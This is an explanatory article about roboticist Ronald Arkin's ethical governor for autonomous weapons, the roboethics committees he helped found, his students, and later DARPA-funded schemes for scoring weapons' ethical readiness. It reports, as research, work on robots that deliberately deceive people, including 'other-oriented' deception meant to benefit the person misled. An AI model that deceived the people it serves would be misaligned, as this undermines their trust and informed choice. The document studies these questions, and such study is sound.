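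Arkin cited Heyns's report as an example of the moratorium he supported, but Heyns wanted states to suspend testing as well as deployment, which could have stopped some of the research that Arkin hoped would settle the question. Arkin's doubts about enforcement also apply to a moratorium, at least if states have to trust one another to observe it.

Arkin continued to make the humanitarian case in a chapter for UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office. He repeated the six reasons why robots might do better and described the governor and its healthcare version. He called the field very young and thought battlefield use was "likely a decade or two away". He also told Communications of the ACM that weapons with limited autonomy already existed, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, which fires at incoming missiles. Any ban would have to specify whether it covered such systems.

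In 2019, Arkin joined Russell, the AI researcher Toby Walsh, the defence analyst Paul Scharre and others in a proposal titled *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*. Russell and Walsh had campaigned for a ban. The group proposed a time-limited moratorium on developing, deploying, transferring and using autonomous weapons that target people, with possible exceptions for some classes of weapon. It also proposed principles for human involvement in the use of force, measures against accidental escalation and proliferation, and research into reducing harm to civilians.

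Both sides compromised. Arkin accepted a pause that covered development, which went further than his 2014 wording. Supporters of a ban accepted a temporary measure and signed a proposal stating that AI could improve compliance with the laws of war. They had become willing to acknowledge Arkin's argument in print, though the proposal does not show that they thought robots would ever achieve this improvement.

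### The UN talks in 2026

Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) described 2026 as a turning point for international regulation. At the end of the year, states were due to vote on whether to continue the UN's work to identify possible elements of rules. If they voted against it, they would have to develop new procedures within the UN or seek regulation outside it.

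The article also argued that a "ban or bust" discourse was hiding how much states might already agree on. Arkin had long held a position between those extremes, but the governor itself has had little visible effect on the diplomacy. It still appears in technical work, such as the 2026 paper *Mechanical Conscience*.

Arkin's wider argument is more directly relevant to any future rules, whose drafters would probably have to decide whether to treat a weapon that hunts submarines differently from one that looks for fighters in a city. Arkin and critics such as Heyns and Sparrow agree more on that question than the dispute over a ban suggests, since all three accept that machines could follow the law more reliably in some settings than in others.

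## Which robot ethics bodies did Arkin help build, and who continues the work?

Arkin helped organise robot ethics as a field before he designed the governor. Robot ethics, or roboethics, studies the ethical questions that arise from making and using robots, so it is wider than machine ethics. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word "roboethics" in 2002, according to IRI's *Roboethics*, a history of the subject from a robotics institute in Barcelona.

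Veruggio's organisation, the Scuola di Robotica in Genoa, held the first international symposium on roboethics in Sanremo in January 2004 with a robotics laboratory in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome. *The Birth of Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2005) describes two days of intense debate among roboticists, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui noticed that some participants regarded their work as purely technical and felt no moral responsibility for it. Others cared about near-term questions, such as whether robots would respect social conventions, or about long-term ones, such as the gap between rich and poor countries. Arkin, a prominent guest rather than an organiser, gave an invited talk called "Bombs, Bonding, and Bondage" and chaired a session on humans and humanoids.

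### The technical committee on robot ethics

Arkin helped found the technical committee on robot ethics that the Robotics and Automation Society (IEEE-RAS) set up in 2004. The society is part of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body. Veruggio names Arkin, Kazuo Tanie and Paolo Dario as members of the committee. Dario came from the Pisa laboratory that had co-organised the Sanremo symposium. According to Arkin's curriculum vitae, he was a founding co-chair and served until 2009. He also held an elected seat on the society's administrative committee in 2004, which put him in a good position to help start the ethics committee.

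The founding declaration, which IRI reproduces, tasked the technical committee with studying "unintended warfare uses of robotics research results" and preserving human integrity when people interact with robots or bionic systems. The committee was to do this through events and publications, and the declaration doesn't mention any power to make binding rules.

The committee's three members organised a workshop at the society's main conference, in Barcelona in April 2005. Veruggio spoke on the birth of roboethics, Arkin on robots in warfare, Dario on bionic systems and Takanori Shibata on "artificial emotional creatures". Other speakers covered scientific method, theology, and how people in Japan and Europe perceive robots.

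This was more than a year before the US Army began to fund Arkin's work on the governor. In February 2006, he spoke at a week-long meeting in Genoa that the Scuola di Robotica coordinated, where about 50 researchers worked on a "roadmap" for roboethics. One of the roadmap's questions was how far engineers can go in "embodying ethics in a robot". Arkin's talk was subtitled "Towards an Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment", and the Army project that started that July had almost the same name. The early roboethics meetings may therefore have had as much influence on Arkin's project as he had on them.

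At the next workshop, in Rome in 2007, Veruggio presented the finished roadmap, which focused on people's near-term responsibilities and left out robot consciousness and free will. Arkin chaired a session on methodology and gave a paper on lethal robots. In 2009, he co-chaired the series' workshop in Kobe, which added environmental questions and technical dependability to the programme. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan presented the responsibility advisor from Arkin's architecture to the roboticists there.

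The committee continued after its founders stopped leading it, which is better evidence of lasting influence than the title of co-chair. A fourth workshop took place in Shanghai in 2011, and about two years later IEEE-RAS described the committee as "in its third generation". Its activities were still workshops, special sessions, publications and talks, according to IEEE-RAS. IEEE-RAS's *Robot Ethics* lists four chairs, who work in Norway, Japan, Britain and Brazil, and Arkin is not among them.

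The subject matter has also changed. Scheutz (2013), in *What Is Robot Ethics?*, wrote that military robots were initially a main focus of discussion, but that social robots had become increasingly important. In his example, a robot is looking after an elderly person who is in agonising pain and asks for medication. The robot has to consult a human supervisor first, but nobody answers, so it must either break the rule or leave the person in pain. Only the emphasis shifted, since just one of the seven talks in Barcelona had been about war.

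The roboticist George Bekey, who had edited a 1997 book with Arkin, also took part in the committee. In the interview *Robots and Ethics*, Bekey says that he accepted large US defence contracts in the 1990s and became increasingly uncomfortable with work on military robots. He later wrote a widely cited report on the risks and ethics of such robots with Patrick Lin and Keith Abney. Bekey acknowledged that Arkin's work came first but said that his own team put more emphasis on philosophy. Because Bekey had found Lin through a news item, the report is weak evidence of what the committee achieved.

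### Later posts at the IEEE

Arkin has held many other IEEE posts. For several of them, the available record shows only that he served.

| Body | Arkin's post | Years | Known output |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-RAS human rights and ethics committee | Co-chair | 2006–2011 | None; post only |
| Board of governors, IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology | Elected member | 2010–2012 | None; post only |
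| Affective computing committee, IEEE Global Initiative | Chair | 2016–2018 | A chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design* |
| IEEE working group P7014.1, on emulated empathy | Member | Since 2024 | None; membership only |

Arkin made his clearest contribution to the Society on Social Implications of Technology in spring 2009, before he joined its board. As the robotics society's liaison to it, he organised a special section on lethal robots in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*. The same issue carried his article "Ethical Robots in Warfare", which presented the argument for the governor to engineers who did not work on robots.

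From 2012 to 2021, Arkin was also one of the society's distinguished lecturers. His curriculum vitae lists ten of these lectures, in the United States, New Zealand, Ireland and Australia. Six were about robots that deceive, and only two had titles about lethal weapons.

The IEEE's standards arm launched the Global Initiative, a larger undertaking, in early 2016 to address the ethics of AI and autonomous systems. A co-chair of one of the initiative's committees, writing in Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), was delighted by the IEEE's international reach because most earlier ethics initiatives had been national. The first draft of the initiative's guidelines, also titled *Ethically Aligned Design*, came out that December and drew more than 200 pages of comments.

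Arkin sat on the executive committee and chaired the group on affective computing, the study of machines that recognise or imitate emotions. He was qualified for this because he had worked on emotion in robots for Sony and later for Samsung, well before his ethical governor. His group wrote the chapter collectively, so it doesn't show which recommendations were his.

In *Ethics and Autonomous Systems* (2016), Arkin wrote that it was not a roboticist's place "to tell the world what is right and wrong". Roboticists should instead, he said, point out which questions need discussion. He chose driverless cars, battlefield robots and intimate robots, and thought that people were hardly discussing intimate robots. This modest view of the job suits committees that hold workshops and issue guidance. Arkin did not keep to it entirely, since in the same article he called the current level of civilian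 casualties "utterly unacceptable" and argued that technology must help to reduce it.

Arkin is a member of working group P7014.1, which is preparing a recommended practice on AI systems that act as partners to people and imitate empathy. The subject is close to his earlier work on emotion, but his membership alone does not show that he has influenced the text.

### Students and collaborators

Arkin lists 14 doctoral students. Most wrote theses on technical subjects such as sensing, robot teams and tool use, and none wrote one on the governor. Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, who co-wrote papers on the governor, are not on the list.

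Alan Wagner is the former student who most clearly continues the work. He finished his doctorate in 2009 with a thesis on trust and relationships between people and robots, and is now a professor at Penn State. He helped write the paper on the responsibility advisor, and he and Arkin studied how a robot could recognise when it should deceive someone. *Time* magazine included their "deceitful robots" in its list of the 50 best inventions of 2010.

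From 2019 to 2023, Arkin and Wagner worked with the ethicist Jason Borenstein on robots that interact with people in everyday life, with $500,000 from the US National Science Foundation. The governor could rely on the laws of war, but no such code exists for a robot in somebody's home, so the group explored a design that could draw on several ethical frameworks, with "moral emotions" mediating between them. They also asked whether a robot should follow the moral judgments of ordinary people or those of experts. In 2024, they and several colleagues compared people's recommendations about robot deception with those of a large language model. Shengkang Chen, another of Arkin's doctoral students, also worked on the multi-framework design, although his thesis was about dividing tasks among robots.

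Jaeeun Shim, who worked with Arkin on the healthcare governor, was the doctoral student most directly involved in reusing the original design. Shim's 2017 thesis was about "other-oriented" deception, in which a robot misleads a person for that person's benefit, and a related paper applied the idea to search and rescue. Arkin lists Shim as a software engineer at Microsoft, so this line of research may not have continued after the doctorate.

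Robin Murphy, now a professor at Texas A&M University, has also written on robot ethics, but there is little reason to credit Arkin for that work. He trained her as a roboticist before he took up ethics himself. She finished in 1992, 12 years before the Sanremo symposium, and their joint papers are about navigation and combining data from sensors.

### Scoring a weapon before anyone uses it

Arkin and Wagner have recently returned to the subject of weapons. In 2025, with Leete Skinner and Mark Hoffman of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, they proposed a score for measuring whether an autonomous weapon is legally and ethically ready for a particular mission. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work. Unlike the governor, the score is for testers and commanders to use before a mission, when they decide whether to send the weapon.

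*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a method that starts with the claim that a weapon acts ethically. Nobody can prove this directly, so the designers divide it into claims that the weapon satisfies five principles: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They keep dividing these into smaller claims, forming a tree, until they reach ones they can check against evidence, such as what the weapon's sensors detected in a simulation.

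For each of the five principles, the weapon gets an Autonomy Readiness Level. This consists of a number for compliance with the law and an optional letter for ethical abilities that go further:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The proposed use is illegal |
| 1 | The weapon meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it |
| 2 and above | Increasing percentage improvements on that minimum |
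| A | Actively tries to reduce civilian harm (double intention) |
| B | Takes account of military honour |
| C | Offers assurance about whether going to war is just |
| D | Can reason about context to help with difficult choices |

A weapon with a 2A for responsibility, for instance, would do better than the legal minimum and also try to reduce civilian deaths.

Three inputs determine the levels. Before running any simulation, the designers work out ethical difficulty, which is how hard the mission is, and ethical capability, which they assess from the weapon's specifications, design and test records. Ethical activity is what the weapon does in many simulated variants of the mission. Separating difficulty from activity is sensible, because a weapon that behaves well in an empty desert may not in a city. But Arkin and colleagues give no formula for combining the three inputs.

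The letters go beyond Arkin's earlier test of legal compliance and partly address Human Rights Watch's example of the child with a gun. The 2025 paper includes nearly the same case, in which the question is whether there is an alternative to attacking child soldiers even when an attack would be legal. A weapon that could help with such a choice might earn a D. But the letters are optional, so a weapon could pass without one.

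It is unclear what a percentage improvement on legality would mean in this scheme, since an attack is usually either lawful or not. The letters also do not quite match the ethical concerns that Arkin and colleagues set out. One of those concerns is the effect of an attack after the war, when the families of the dead may become new enemies, but C is about whether the war itself was just.

A larger problem for Arkin's original thesis is that the baseline is a lawyer's minimum standard, not the conduct of human soldiers. Even a high score would not show that a robot behaves better than they do.

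Arkin and colleagues illustrate the method with the governor's 2009 convoy scenario. They report no test results, and the tree was still under development. A follow-up on measuring ethical difficulty was on the programme of an ethics conference in St. Louis in April 2026. Wagner is its first author and Arkin its second, a small sign that Wagner is taking over from Arkin.

### A rival benchmark

Another DARPA-funded team has gone further with testing. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that also produces Autonomy Readiness Levels and uses the same five principles. The benchmark's tree ends in 135 observations, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle.

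REBAR rates the difficulty of each observation from 0 to 100. The rating is cautious because it is based on the easiest condition, so a flight in thick fog but no rain counts as easy. A drone's score on a group of tests is the lowest difficulty among the tests it passes, and a separate confidence figure gives the share of tests passed.

Suppose a group has tests with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. A drone that passes all three tests gets a score of 30 with 100% confidence. If it fails the easiest test on a second run, its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to 67%. Across the two runs, its average score is 40 and its average confidence is 83%. Because failing an easy test can improve the score, anyone who ignores the confidence figure could badly misjudge the drone.

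Diller and colleagues tried this on a simulated drone that searched for military targets, such as a mobile radar, in 215 versions of the scenario. The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets when civilians were close by, even in easy conditions, and the team concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. Better sensors alone would not have fixed this, because the drone could already identify civilians.

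REBAR cites none of Arkin's work in its 22 references. The vocabulary it shares with Arkin's work probably comes from DARPA, since Arkin and colleagues took their aims from the agency's programme page and the five principles from its 2024 call for proposals. The principles go back to a 2019 document by a Pentagon advisory board. Arkin could have influenced the agency. He spoke on a DARPA panel about the ethics of autonomous systems in 2022, but that does not show that he shaped the programme.

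Diller and colleagues also complain that existing guardrails often block unsafe behaviour without giving the user a reason or a way to override them. Arkin's 2009 design offered both, but they do not cite it, which suggests that the governor is less familiar to engineers who test military robots than to machine ethicists.
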